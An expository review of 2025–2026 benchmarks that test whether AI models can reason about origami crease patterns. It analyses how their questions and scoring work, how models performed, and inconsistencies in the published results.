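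The guidelines for question writers include an example about how many layers form the central part of the crane's body. The compiler's answer is eight. A person then writes three wrong answers that a solver might reach. These could be six, from missing hidden layers; ten, from counting folded edges as extra layers; and four, the number of layers in the wing. Someone also has to decide which part of the folded sheet counts as the centre of the body.

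The compiler supplies the answers to 900 of *ORIGAMISPACE*'s 1,500 multiple-choice questions. Another 350 require identifying the finished object. The compiler can compute the outline of a boat but can't identify it as a boat, so people supply the names and compare them with the images.

In the last 250 questions, the solver must put shuffled pictures of folding steps in order. The benchmark accepts only the tutorial's order as correct, but many origami models have steps that can be done in either order, such as folding the left and right wings. The compiler can't check whether another order would also work, because the steps exist only as pictures.

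### Four compiler errors

If the compiler can't produce one definite folded state, it reports one or more of four errors. Very small patterns should be enough to cause each error.

| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code syntax | The code is incomplete or inconsistent | A line ends at a point that is not on the list |
| Geometrically impossible fold | The angles or fold directions break a rule, or the paper would have to stretch | The coloured square with four valley creases |
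| Self-intersection | The paper would have to pass through itself | A strip with panels of 3, 1 and 3 centimetres and two valley creases |
| Ambiguous state | More than one folded state fits the code | A strip of four equal panels with three valley creases |

The syntax check includes Euler's formula for flat drawings, which says that the number of points minus the number of lines plus the number of faces equals two. The coloured square has nine points, 12 lines and five faces, counting the area outside the paper, and 9 − 12 + 5 = 2. If the code left out one face, the result would be 1. The formula shows only that the lists of points, lines and faces are consistent with each other, so it also holds for the version with four valley creases, which can't fold flat.

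The main text of *ORIGAMISPACE* describes the second error incorrectly, giving Kawasaki's theorem as the condition that the angles around a vertex add up to 360°. This is true of every point inside a flat sheet, so a program that tested it would never reject a vertex. The vertex with angles of 80°, 100°, 70° and 110° would pass, although it can't fold flat.

An appendix gives the correct version, in which alternate angles add up to 180°, but it misstates another rule, "Big-Little-Big", as requiring every angle to be no larger than its two neighbours combined. A vertex with angles of 170°, 10°, 5°, 160°, 5° and 10° breaks this requirement, but some choice of mountain and valley creases still lets it fold flat because its alternate angles add up to 180°.

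These errors may be in the text rather than the compiler. The benchmark's scoring script can call Flat-Folder, which tests the correct sum. According to Ku's *Flat-Folder*, the program adds up every second angle around a vertex and marks the vertex with a red circle if the total is off by more than 0.00001 radians (less than a thousandth of a degree).

The scoring script, which grades crease patterns that models write themselves, has more serious gaps. The paper's appendix describes several parts of it as placeholders. The script's Kawasaki and Maekawa tests always return "true", which does little harm if the compiler has already rejected the impossible patterns. Its comparison of layer orders always returns 0.5, so a model gains nothing by getting the layers right. Even a perfect copy of the reference pattern would score 0.85 out of 1 for its final folded state. These gaps don't affect the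 multiple-choice answers, which don't depend on the script.

### Whether a crease pattern has only one answer

*ORIGAMISPACE* also states that a crease pattern "uniquely determines" the folded shape, subject to constraints, which is hard to reconcile with the ambiguous-state error. The claim is correct for the outline and the position of each face, but wrong for layer order, as the strip with three valleys shows.

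When the compiler finds an ambiguous pattern, it can suggest a fix, such as a rule that one layer lies above another. With that rule in the code, the compiler can return a single state. But the rule does not appear in the drawing, so a model that receives only the drawing can't work out which state the answer key uses.

The researchers checked by hand that all 350 patterns compile. If they left out every ambiguous pattern, each layer-order question has one answer. If they instead repaired some patterns with extra rules, a model could give a physically correct answer and be marked wrong. Layer-count questions, like the one about the crane, have one answer either way, because every valid stack has the same number of layers at a given spot.

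The compiler also folds every model flat, but some of the models are not flat, including a masu box (a traditional open box), a hot-air balloon and a box with a separate lid and base. For these, a person has to judge whether the flat result matches the photograph. The guidelines for question writers include one example question about a point raised above the table and another about a region on a curved surface. A flat-folding calculation alone cannot answer such questions, because a flat-folded sheet has no raised points or curved surfaces.

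### Simulated folds and deliberately broken patterns

*GamiBench* uses several programs in turn to produce a picture of each folded model. The researchers took 186 crease patterns from Flat-Folder and checked them in Oriedita, an open-source origami editor whose built-in checker, CAMv, tests conditions such as Kawasaki's and Maekawa's theorems. They then folded each pattern in Origami Simulator, exported the result as a three-dimensional mesh and rendered it with fixed lighting and camera settings. Of the six possible viewpoints (front, back, top, bottom, left and right), people selected two that looked plausible for each model.

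The simulator tries to fold all the creases at once, whereas a person folds paper in steps. According to Ghassaei's *Origami Simulator*, it treats each crease as a source of force on the sheet and repeatedly calculates the small movements that result. The picture used as the correct answer therefore shows whatever shape the simulation reached, which may not be the flat folded state that Flat-Folder computes. That picture may be good enough for recognising a butterfly, but it is weak evidence of the order of the hidden layers.

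Each of the 186 patterns also has an impossible version, which the researchers made by breaking the rules, for example with inconsistent fold directions. In their butterfly example, they inverted some creases and removed others. Reversing or removing a single crease at a vertex is enough to make a pattern impossible, because it violates Maekawa's theorem.

CAMv is well suited to confirming that these patterns are impossible, because one bad vertex rules out a flat fold. It is less conclusive for the regular patterns, since a pattern can pass at every vertex and still be impossible to fold. This matters little because the regular patterns come from a collection in which Flat-Folder had already found a folded state for every example.

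Five people reviewed the finished questions for duplicates, mirrored models and wrong options that looked too similar to the right one. Outsiders would find it harder to recheck the geometry, because *GamiBench Dataset*, the description of the public release, lists folders of images and two configuration files for running the test, but no crease-pattern files or meshes. They could find the originals of the regular patterns in Flat-Folder, but they would have to reconstruct the impossible versions from the images because Flat-Folder has no originals for them.

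### Folds written as a program

The OrigamiBench benchmark in *Can AI Understand the Language of Origami?* describes the folding itself. An earlier workshop paper, *OrigamiBench*, presented an interactive version in which models propose folds and receive feedback. The later paper uses multiple-choice questions and defines a small programming language for folds. Each basic fold consists of a line (given by two points), a direction (M or V), and the numbers of the layers that move.

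The opening example can be written as two statements in this language. The sheet is three units wide, so its centre is at (1.5, 1.5). Suppose the layers are numbered from 0 at the bottom, the left half moves in the first fold, and the upper half moves in the second.

```
(fold (line (point 1.5 0) (point 1.5 3)) V (0))
(fold (line (point 0 1.5) (point 3 1.5)) V (0 1))
```

The first statement folds the left half onto the right half, which makes a vertical valley crease. The sheet now has two layers, 0 and 1. The second statement folds both layers down along the horizontal line. Together, the two statements produce all four creases of the original drawing, with the correct directions, although neither specifies a mountain fold.

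The Rabbit Ear software library works out the new creases after each statement. Flat-Folder then looks for a valid folded state. If it finds one, the program draws the front and back of the folded paper and moves on to the next statement. Otherwise, the program marks the fold as invalid and leaves the paper unchanged.

The choice of layers can determine whether a fold is possible. If the second statement selected only layer 1, the yellow quarter would have to fold down while the green quarter, still joined to it, stayed in place. Only three creases would meet at the centre, so Flat-Folder should reject the fold.

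Some folds have to happen together, so a "combine" statement computes several folds from the same starting state. The language has short names for common combinations, such as "pleat" for one valley fold and one mountain fold. The paper's longest worked example makes a whale in 11 statements, the sixth of which adds two valley creases and one mountain crease.

The programs come from three sources. People entered 25 of them from printed-style tutorials, one step at a time, using a tool that rejects invalid folds. A random generator produced another 80. A language model wrote the last 80 and corrected them when the software reported errors.

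The software makes wrong options by changing the line, direction or layers of the correct fold. It discards any result that is invalid or looks the same as another option. For example, on a sheet without coloured quarters, changing the second V above to M would give the same small square.

Changing the line produced three usable wrong answers for 172 of the 173 folding steps, and reversing the direction produced one for 165. Changing just the layers worked for only nine steps, because most such changes gave an invalid fold or an almost identical picture. OrigamiBench therefore contains very few questions that test the choice of layers by itself.

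### How often random folds are valid

The researchers also used random folds to compare their language with crease patterns drawn directly. They generated 50,000 sets of one to eight fold lines, each line with a random direction, and tested every set both ways. For the action programs, the software made the folds one after another, through all the layers each time. For the crease patterns, it drew all the lines on the flat sheet at once, and each line kept the same direction along its whole length. With eight folds, 18.6% of the action programs were valid, compared with almost none of the crease patterns.

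The second method had little chance of working because eight random lines nearly always cross somewhere inside the sheet. Where two lines cross, four creases meet. Since each line is either all mountain or all valley, the four creases are either all the same kind or two of each, and Maekawa's theorem rules out both. In the coloured square, the horizontal line avoids this problem by changing from mountain to valley at the centre.

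The experiment shows that folding step by step produces these changes of direction automatically. But it is not a fair test of crease patterns in general, because a better generator could choose angles that satisfy Kawasaki's theorem and let a line change direction where it crosses another.

The 18.6% figure partly reflects the software and the way the researchers chose the fold lines. The rules of flat folding can't explain the failures, because an idealised sheet that is already folded flat can always fold again along a line that crosses it, provided that all the layers move together. One likely cause is that folding makes the paper smaller, while the random points still come from the area of the original sheet, so some lines may miss the paper. A program also counts as invalid if Rabbit Ear can't carry out one of the folds, or if Flat-Folder doesn't return a layer order that matches the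 requested directions.

### Shared patterns and difficulty labels

*GamiBench*'s regular patterns and the OrigamiBench questions that show no folding instruction both come from Flat-Folder's collection of 366 patterns. Both benchmarks use the same dolphin, for example. A model's results on the two are therefore not fully independent evidence.

The collection contains finished crease patterns without folding steps. OrigamiBench obtained the steps with *Creasy*, a program that turns a flat-foldable crease pattern into a folding sequence, and rendered each stage to get the correct picture. The designer may have folded the model in a different order.

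A rendered picture also shows only one folded state, although patterns such as Ryujin 2.1 have a vast number. Ku explains that Flat-Folder displays the first state it finds unless the user chooses another. Showing the first state is acceptable if the states look alike from outside or if the wrong options are clearly different, but it would not settle a question about hidden layers.

Researchers choose the difficulty labels, and each benchmark uses a different measure. GamiBench calls a pattern complex if it has at least 40 creases. OrigamiBench adds the number of vertices to the number of edges, and labels totals up to 300 easy and those above 800 hard. ORIGAMISPACE counts folding steps, with 3 to 9 labeled easy, 10 to 19 medium and 20 to 30 hard. The traditional crane is easy by OrigamiBench's measure but medium by ORIGAMISPACE's.

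The step counts in *ORIGAMISPACE* are also inconsistent. Its main text gives an average of 8.2 steps and a maximum of 25, but some of the hard models in its full list have 30 steps. The list has 112 easy models and 92 hard ones, so the average would be above 10 even if every model had the fewest steps its label allows.

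## Choosing the folded object that a crease pattern makes

Two benchmarks from 2025 test whether a vision-language model can pick the object that a crease pattern folds into. *ORIGAMISPACE*, published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, has the model choose from a list of names and also asks about individual parts of the folded sheet. In *GamiBench*, the model chooses among pictures and can answer that the pattern is impossible. Both tested models from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

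### Five kinds of question

In *ORIGAMISPACE*'s 350 naming questions, a model sees a crease pattern and chooses one of four names. Each wrong object had to be plausible for the creases, but look clearly different from the right one and belong to a different category. A question about a cat could offer a hat or a fish but not a lion. These two differences make the questions easier, because a rough idea of the outline is often enough to choose between a crane and a box.

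Naming also tests recognition, because a solver who works out the outline perfectly must still recognise it as a stylised animal or tool. *Origami as a Real-Image Benchmark for Procedural State-Transition Reasoning* measured how well people do this with photographs of 348 finished designs. Crowdworkers saw each photograph with either its true name or a randomly chosen wrong one, and judged whether the name fitted. They were right 83.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing among four very different objects is probably easier, and *ORIGAMISPACE* checked its object names for possible confusion. Even so, solvers may get some naming questions wrong because they don't recognise the finished shape.

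The 250 ordering questions use shuffled pictures of the folding steps, an average of 7.5 per question, instead of a crease pattern. A wrong option might swap two neighbouring steps or put the last step first. Solvers can often place a picture in the sequence by noticing how small or detailed the paper has become, without predicting any fold.

The other 900 questions return to the crease pattern and ask about parts of the folded sheet. In 300 of them, the model must work out where a marked point ends up, and sometimes which way the paper faces there. In an example from the guidelines for question writers, the point lands at (10, 5, 3), facing upwards. The suggested wrong answers include (10, 5, 0) facing upwards, (10, 5, 3) facing downwards, and (−10, 5, 3) facing upwards. These represent plausible mistakes, such as forgetting that the point is above the table or confusing it with its mirror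 image.

However, a solver can work out the answer from these options without looking at the crease pattern. Each wrong option changes a single detail of the correct one, so picking the most common value for every detail gives (10, 5, 3) facing upwards. If many of the real questions follow this example, a model could score well above 25% on them without locating any points.

Another 300 questions are about either the number of layers in a region or their order. In one example, the task is to name, in order, the surfaces a drill would meet going down through the wing of a paper aeroplane. The right answer is S1, S4, S2, and the wrong ones include S1, S2, S4 and a list that leaves out the bottom layer. *ORIGAMISPACE* gives one score for both types. A solver can count layers just from where the faces land, so a good layering score is weak evidence that a model worked out which face lies above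 which.

The last 300 questions are about how an angle, distance or area changes. In one example, two parallel lines on the flat sheet become neighbouring edges of a wing, with an angle of 60° between them. A single crease between the lines, at 30° to both, would produce this angle, because folding reflects one line across the crease and leaves the two lines 30° on either side of it. The wrong options include 0°, which would be right if the lines stayed parallel, and the familiar angles 45° and 90°.

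Some questions about change are much easier. One asks for the surface area of a 16 cm² square of paper after it becomes part of a curved surface. Anyone who knows that paper does not stretch can tell that the area is still 16 cm² without looking at the diagram.

### How models compared with people

The researchers tested 13 models and averaged three runs of each. They also tested five laypeople from a crowdsourcing platform and three people with long origami experience. The table shows the two strongest models, GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), and one of the weakest open models, MiniCPM-o 2.6. Random guessing would score 25% on every task.

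| Task (% correct) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Laypeople | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the shape | 42.71 | 42.68 | 26.99 | 51.18 | 98.45 |
| Ordering the steps | 51.81 | 53.45 | 30.11 | 88.52 | 100.00 |
| Locating a point | 48.24 | 49.06 | 28.98 | 55.12 | 96.44 |
| Analysing layers | 50.42 | 47.68 | 30.50 | 50.55 | 92.10 |
| Predicting geometric change | 46.72 | 47.10 | 23.75 | 50.15 | 85.38 |

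On layering, GPT-4o did as well as the laypeople. This may be more because laypeople find crease patterns hard than because GPT-4o reads them well, since many people have never had to read one. The laypeople got only about half of the answers right in all four tasks that use crease patterns, and the better of the two leading models was never more than nine points behind them.

The ordering task is a fairer comparison between models and laypeople because it needs no special notation. Laypeople scored 88.52%, and the best model scored 53.45%. Part of that gap could come from models' difficulty handling seven or eight images at once. A model that mixes up pictures 3 and 5 will choose the wrong sequence even if it interprets every fold correctly.

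*Origami as a Real-Image Benchmark for Procedural State-Transition Reasoning*, published in November 2026, reports a more recent test with photographs. GPT-5.6 Sol received photographs of the steps in the right order, along with written instructions, and had to issue the folding commands to a simulator. It completed 855 of the 2,505 steps, or 34.1%. Because a run ended after three failed attempts at any step, the model attempted only 1,124 steps, of which it completed 76%.

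The origami experts did far better than everyone else in *ORIGAMISPACE*, but their scores don't show how they reached their answers. An expert may recognise the crane's crease pattern from having folded many cranes, which would make a naming question a test of memory. Some questions may also be faulty. The experts' lowest score was 85.38%, for geometric change, and a few of their "errors" could be errors in the answer key, because the compiler folds every design flat even though some are not flat when finished.

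Newer results on locating points suggest that these scores are a poor guide to current models. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 300 questions. In each, the model sees dots on a flat sheet and must match them to lettered dots on the folded sheet. GPT-6 Astra got 69.33% right, and no other model scored above 10.33%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9.67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.00%.

The chance level in that test is only 2.18%, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 3.00% doesn't show that it locates points less well than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 49.06% with four options. The test does show a difference of about 60 points between two OpenAI models on the same questions. GPT-4o's score in *ORIGAMISPACE* would not have predicted GPT-6 Astra's result.

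### Which questions were hardest

*ORIGAMISPACE* concludes that models do worst on spatial relations, meaning questions about points, layers and geometric change, and that geometric change is especially hard. However, its two best models did worst on naming the shape. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 42.7% on naming, but averaged 48.5% and 47.9% on the three kinds of spatial-relations question. The other two closed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also did worst on naming.

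The conclusion fits the open models better. Eight of the nine scored lowest on geometric change, and the ninth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored lowest on layers. But their scores on geometric change range from 23.75% to 32.48%, which is close to chance. Most of these models did little better than guessing on any task, so small gaps between their scores are weak evidence of which task is harder.

Averaged over all 13 models, the score for geometric change is the lowest at 32.7%, half a percentage point below naming. The three spatial-relations scores average 34.5%, which is above naming. The conclusion is therefore right about geometric change, though only narrowly, and wrong about spatial relations as a whole.

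The stronger models scored lowest on naming, possibly because a naming question requires working out the overall shape and linking it to a word, whereas a question about a single point can be solved by following one part of the sheet. The wrong options may also be easier to rule out in the spatial-relations questions, as in the example with coordinates. The scores can't separate these explanations, because the tasks differ in both respects.

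### Choosing between pictures

In *GamiBench*, models don't need to connect a shape with a word, because the options are four pictures and E, "impossible". The researchers tested 21 models on the 186 valid patterns and their impossible versions, and scored simple patterns separately from complex ones (40 or more creases). They ran most models at a temperature of 0, which makes their answers as repeatable as possible.

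They report two accuracy scores. The first is the share of valid patterns for which the model picks the right picture, and the second is the share of impossible patterns for which it answers E. Two further measures apply only to valid patterns.

Viewpoint consistency uses a second picture of the correct design, taken from another angle. If N is the number of valid patterns, C the number that the model gets right with the first picture, and R the number of those that it also gets right with the second, then

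accuracy = C / N

viewpoint consistency = R / C.

The second measure divides by C instead of N, so it excludes every pattern the model got wrong at first. A model that gets only ten patterns right, then gets nine of them right again, scores 90%.

The impossible fold selection rate measures false alarms. If the model answers E for F of the valid patterns, the rate is

F / N.

A high false-alarm rate is bad because all of those patterns can be folded. The rate has to be read together with accuracy on impossible patterns, because a model that always answers E would correctly label every impossible pattern but have a false-alarm rate of 100%.

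| Model (% of patterns) | Right picture, simple | Right picture, complex | Impossible patterns caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3 | 60.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 38.7 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 43.8 | 10.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 34.7 | 48.2 | 8.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.5 | 43.8 | 0.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 26.5 | 24.8 | 41.1 |
| Average of all 21 models | 38.9 | 38.7 | 9.7 |

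The last column averages each model's results for simple and complex patterns. With five options, a random guesser would score 20% in every column.

On *GamiBench*, GPT-5, released in 2025, was clearly the best at choosing the right picture, with a score of 67.3%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 38.7% and 61.2%, roughly in line with their 42.7% for naming in *ORIGAMISPACE*. The two results support each other to some extent, since one test uses pictures and the other uses names. However, both benchmarks took crease patterns from Flat-Folder's collection, and *GamiBench* chose its wrong pictures at random, which makes them easier to eliminate. *GamiBench* also has no human scores, so we can't tell how GPT-5's result compares with human performance.

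### Whether more creases made the task harder

In the *GamiBench* paper's table, the 21 models have almost the same average score on simple and complex patterns (38.9% and 38.7%). Twelve models did better on simple patterns and nine on complex ones. These results don't support the paper's claim that models did 10 to 15 points better on simple patterns, which the paper presents as evidence that its difficulty levels work.

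Closed models did slightly worse on complex patterns than on simple ones, while open models did slightly better. The 11 closed models averaged 43.6% on simple patterns and 40.0% on complex ones, and the ten open models averaged 33.7% and 37.3%. Some individual models differed much more. GPT-4o scored 22.5 points lower on complex patterns than on simple ones, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 19.3 points higher.

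The paper's limitations section mentions some of these reversals and suggests that the number of creases doesn't fully capture difficulty. This is plausible, because a symmetrical pattern with 60 creases may be easier to recognise than an irregular one with 30. A complex design may also have a distinctive outline, such as the wings of a butterfly, which could help more than the extra creases hurt when the three wrong pictures come from unrelated designs.

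The lack of a gap also weakens the paper's conclusion that accuracy "declined sharply" when a task required several steps of reasoning. The benchmark compares patterns with fewer and more creases, which doesn't directly measure the number of steps, because one fold through several layers can make many creases at once. According to the paper's own limitations section, the benchmark contains no true multi-step tasks, such as predicting the stages between the flat sheet and the finished object.

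### Recognising the same object from another side

The paper contains two different sets of viewpoint-consistency scores for GPT-5. The text gives 69.7% for simple patterns and 65.1% for complex ones, while the table gives 88.4% and 88.9%. The paper describes GPT-5's understanding of three-dimensional shape as stable, so it matters which pair is right.

The accuracy scores are consistent with a split of the 186 valid patterns into 49 simple and 137 complex ones. Every model's accuracy on simple patterns corresponds to a whole number out of 49, and every accuracy on complex patterns to a whole number out of 137. GPT-5's scores of 67.3% and 60.6% therefore correspond to 33 simple patterns and 83 complex ones, which are the two values of C in the formula.

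The scores in the text fit those numbers, since 23 out of 33 is 69.7% and 54 out of 83 is 65.1%. The table's 88.4% for simple patterns is not possible, because 29 out of 33 is 87.9% and 30 out of 33 is 90.9%. Its 88.9% for complex patterns is not possible either, because 73 out of 83 is 88.0% and 74 out of 83 is 89.2%. The text gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet a consistency of up to 82.4%, which matches 14 of its 17 correct simple patterns, but the table has 82.0%, which doesn't match any number of patterns out of 17.

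The lower scores are therefore more likely to follow the paper's definition. If those scores are right, GPT-5 chose the correct picture from the first angle for 116 of the 186 patterns (62%) and from both angles for 77 (41%).

Even the lower scores may overstate GPT-5's ability to recognise objects from different sides, because the second question uses the same three wrong pictures as the first. For example, the correct picture in the first question might show a butterfly from the front, and the wrong ones a dolphin, a box and a crane. A model might choose the butterfly because the other three clearly don't match the creases. The second question would then show the butterfly from behind, with the same three wrong pictures. A model that doesn't answer "impossible" can reject those three again and choose the butterfly without recognising it from behind.

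Replacing the three wrong pictures in the second question would make this harder. The researchers kept them the same so that only the viewpoint would change, which is a reasonable way to isolate its effect when a model fails. A model that understood the shape should pass the second question easily, but by the lower scores GPT-5 failed it for 39 of the 116 patterns. Some of its first answers were probably lucky guesses or depended on a feature visible from only one side.

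### Patterns that can't be folded

GPT-5 identified 6.1% of the simple impossible patterns and 10.6% of the complex ones, for an average of 8.4%. The 21 models averaged 9.7%, less than half the score expected from random guessing. Most of them rarely chose E when it was the right answer, and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking never did.

The models that were best at identifying impossible patterns were poor at recognising shapes. Mistral Medium 3.1 identified 41.1%, but had the lowest average of all 21 models on the valid patterns. GPT-4o mini was second with 28.3%, and no other model did better than random guessing. These two may check the creases more carefully, or they may simply choose E more readily.

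False-alarm rates should help distinguish between these explanations, but the published rates are hard to believe. According to them, models answered E for an average of about 24% of valid patterns and 9.7% of impossible ones. For GPT-5, the rates on simple patterns are 25.4% and 6.1%. If the rates are correct, 19 of the 21 models called valid patterns impossible more often than they did impossible ones.

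Again, the percentages don't fit the number of patterns. None of the 21 false-alarm rates for the 49 simple patterns corresponds to a whole number out of 49. All 21 correspond to a whole number out of 126, and so do 20 of the 21 rates for the 137 complex patterns. The rates probably come from a different set of questions than the accuracy scores, or from a different calculation.

The text adds to the confusion by giving the closed models' false-alarm rates as typically between 0 and 14%, while the table shows 15.1% to 34.9%. The range in the text is much closer to those models' accuracy on impossible patterns, so the researchers may have mixed up the two measures. They also treat a low rate as a weakness, which makes sense for accuracy but not for false alarms.

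The low accuracy on impossible patterns doesn't depend on these rates. It is strong evidence that the 2025 models seldom rejected unfoldable patterns in this format, but it doesn't show that they lacked the rules for doing so. An impossible butterfly pattern keeps most of the real one's creases, so a model that judges patterns by their general appearance would probably accept it. To find the fault, a model has to check individual vertices, for example by counting mountain and valley creases, and misreading a single line can make that count wrong.

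## Producing the folds instead of choosing an answer

A model that writes its own crease pattern has no answer options to compare or rule out, so a rough idea of the outline is not enough. It has to give the position and direction of every crease and get every vertex right. The OrigamiBench experiment with random fold lines showed that guessing is almost useless.

Scoring becomes harder because several answers can be right. A plain square folded into quarters gives the same small square whichever of its four creases folds the opposite way to the other three. Similarly, different folds can produce the same holes in *MentalBlackboard*'s planning task. A benchmark can compare the model's pattern with one stored pattern, which may penalise a valid alternative, or it can check only the folded result.

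### Writing a crease pattern as code

*ORIGAMISPACE* has 120 generation tasks. The model receives an image of the finished object and the flat layout that the compiler made from the original crease pattern. It must write code for a crease pattern that folds into the same shape. If the compiler can fold the model's pattern into one definite state, a scoring script compares the result with the original on four equally weighted measures.

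| Score | What the script compares |
|---|---|
| Topological structure | The number of points and faces, how many lines meet at each point, and the mix of mountain, valley and border lines |
| Geometric similarity | The positions of points in the folded shape, the angles at its creases and its overall proportions |
| Constraint satisfaction | Which layer-crossing rules apply, and whether the vertices obey Kawasaki's and Maekawa's theorems |
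| Final folded state | The overall folded shape and its layer order |

The position score falls steeply the more the two folded shapes differ. The script scales both shapes so that the farthest point is one unit from the centre, then finds the point on either shape that lies farthest from its nearest neighbour on the other. If the distance between those two points is d, the score is e^(−5d), so a distance of 0.1 gives 0.61 and a distance of 0.5 gives 0.08.

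The topological score is more lenient because it uses counts instead of positions. The coloured square has nine points, so a pattern with 12 would get e^(−0.5 × 3/9), or about 0.85, for its number of points, even if every crease were in the wrong place.

Placeholders in the scoring script award some points automatically. If the researchers used that version, any pattern that compiled got at least 20 out of 100 for constraint satisfaction and 15 for the final folded state.

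### What compiler feedback changed

The researchers first gave each model instructions and examples and had it write the whole pattern in one attempt. They then let the models use the compiler's error reports to revise their patterns for up to ten rounds. GPT-4o's compilation rate rose from 28.56% to 66.92%, and its total similarity score from 42.82 to 52.67.

The similarity score leaves out every pattern that failed to compile. A model that wrote one excellent pattern and 119 broken ones could therefore get a higher total than GPT-4o. Multiplying the similarity score by the compilation rate counts each failure as zero. The last two columns of the table show the result.

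| Model | Compiled, one attempt (%) | Compiled, with feedback (%) | Similarity, one attempt | Similarity, with feedback | Combined, one attempt | Combined, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.56 | 66.92 | 42.82 | 52.67 | 12 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.03 | 65.89 | 42.80 | 53.66 | 13 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.73 | 52.90 | 39.77 | 50.46 | 8 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.55 | 43.81 | 32.68 | 40.58 | 5 | 18 |
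| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 10.18 | 39.08 | 30.19 | 36.72 | 3 | 14 |

On this combined measure, GPT-4o did much worse than its published totals suggest, but it also improved much more, from about 12 to 35 out of 100. Most of the improvement came from more of its patterns compiling. Among the patterns that compiled, its score for the final folded state rose only from 39.06 to 46.07.

Counting failures as zero is sometimes harsh, because a pattern with one misplaced crease scores the same as a nonsensical one. The compiler also rejects ambiguous patterns. When GPT-4o received feedback, ambiguity was its most common error, affecting 17.4% of its patterns. Some of those patterns may have folded into the right shape.

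Feedback also makes it harder to tell what a model understands. An error report can identify the faulty crease or vertex, so a model may be able to fix it without working out the shape of the whole sheet. The researchers found that improvement levelled off after eight to ten rounds and attribute this to the models' limits. But they stopped at ten rounds, so they had little chance to see whether the plateau would last.

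### Training a model with the compiler

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model, on 471 additional designs using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. The model gained reward when a revision improved its pattern. It lost reward when the code failed to compile, and lost a small amount for each action. The main reward, given at the end, was the benchmark's own similarity score.

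After training, the model's compilation rate with feedback rose from 39.08% to 45.17%, its similarity score from 36.72 to 42.57, and its combined score from about 14 to 19. It slightly outperformed the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is more than twice its size, on all three measures.

The trained model may have learned more about folding or learned what the scoring formula rewards, such as having about the right number of points. Its multiple-choice scores could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the researchers don't report any.

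### Following photographs one step at a time

OrigamiTrace, the dataset in *Origami as a Real-Image Benchmark for Procedural State-Transition Reasoning*, divides folding into single steps. It contains 7,221 photographs of 348 designs at successive stages of folding. Each comes with a written instruction for the next step, or a note that the folding is finished. The origami paper is green on one side and orange on the other, and small stickers sometimes mark the points to bring together.

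In each test episode, an AI model starts at a random stage of a design and has to reach a stage up to ten steps later. It issues commands, such as folding or rotating the paper, to an origami simulator, and a person judges whether the commands would produce the next stage. The episode ends after three failed attempts at any step.

When working alone, the model sees the photographs and instructions for every step of the episode, so it only has to find the command that leads from one picture to the next and doesn't have to predict the result of a fold. In the guided version, the model sees the current state of the paper but not the later photographs or the written procedure. A human instructor describes each step, answers questions and explains mistakes, but can't dictate the command.

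| Result (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, alone | GPT-5.6 Sol, guided | Gemma 4 31B, alone | Gemma 4 31B, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes completed | 22.7 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| First attempts that succeeded | 61.3 | 58.5 | 26.3 | 28.6 |
| Failed first attempts later corrected | 38.2 | 50.9 | 8.2 | 14.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, got most steps right at the first attempt but completed fewer than a quarter of the episodes alone. The episodes had about seven steps on average, and one unsolved step ended an episode. At its 76% success rate on the steps it reached, the model would have about a 25% chance of completing five steps in a row and a 6% chance of completing ten.

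The test is more forgiving than real folding in one respect. When the simulator rejects a command, it leaves the paper unchanged, so the model can try again. A person who makes a bad fold has to undo it and work with the extra crease.

Guidance helped GPT-5.6 Sol correct its mistakes, but the model completed only ten more episodes than it had alone. The models tended to ask about the hardest steps, where guidance didn't make up for the missing photographs. Across all three models tested, the success rate on the steps they asked about was 21.9% with guidance and 26.5% on the same steps when the models worked alone. On steps where they asked nothing, guidance raised the success rate from 56.4% to 64.8%.

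The human verdicts add some uncertainty. A second judge rechecked the commands for 50 designs without seeing the original verdicts and agreed with them 86.3% of the time. A mistaken rejection on the third attempt would end an episode. In the guided version, the instructor was also the judge. The increase from 22.7% to 25.6% is therefore weak evidence that guidance helps a model complete a longer sequence.

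### Pairing a model with folding software

Three systems use a learned model to suggest folds or designs, and exact software to apply the rules of folding. *Learn2Fold* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished crease pattern and searches for a sequence of folds. *COrigami*, a Google DeepMind project (Zahavy, Hou and colleagues, 2026), designs a new crease pattern from a description, such as a moose with jagged antlers. *FoldingAgent* (Moriya, Raab and colleagues, 2026) recovers the actions between frames of a folding video.

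| System | What the learned model proposes | What enforces the folding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learn2Fold | Eight candidates for the next fold | A rule-based simulator that discards invalid folds |
| COrigami | A stick figure of the subject, and later the folds that refine its shape | Solvers that fit the figure onto the sheet and build a flat-foldable base |
| FoldingAgent | The actions that lead from one video frame to the next | A simulator that performs each action and keeps track of the layers |

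#### Learn2Fold

Learn2Fold uses a small language model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on about 10,000 expert folding steps. The model takes the crease pattern as a list of points and lines instead of an image. After the simulator discards the invalid folds, a second learned network, called a world model, predicts what each remaining fold would do to the sheet. The system uses these predictions to choose a fold.

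In the main comparison, Learn2Fold completed 89.1% of its targets, averaged over 25 kinds of object. GPT-5.1 completed 67.5%, an unspecified Gemini model 49.4% and GPT-5.2 16.0%. Learn2Fold had an advantage because its language model was trained on folding data in the required format, while the others had only a few examples in their prompts.

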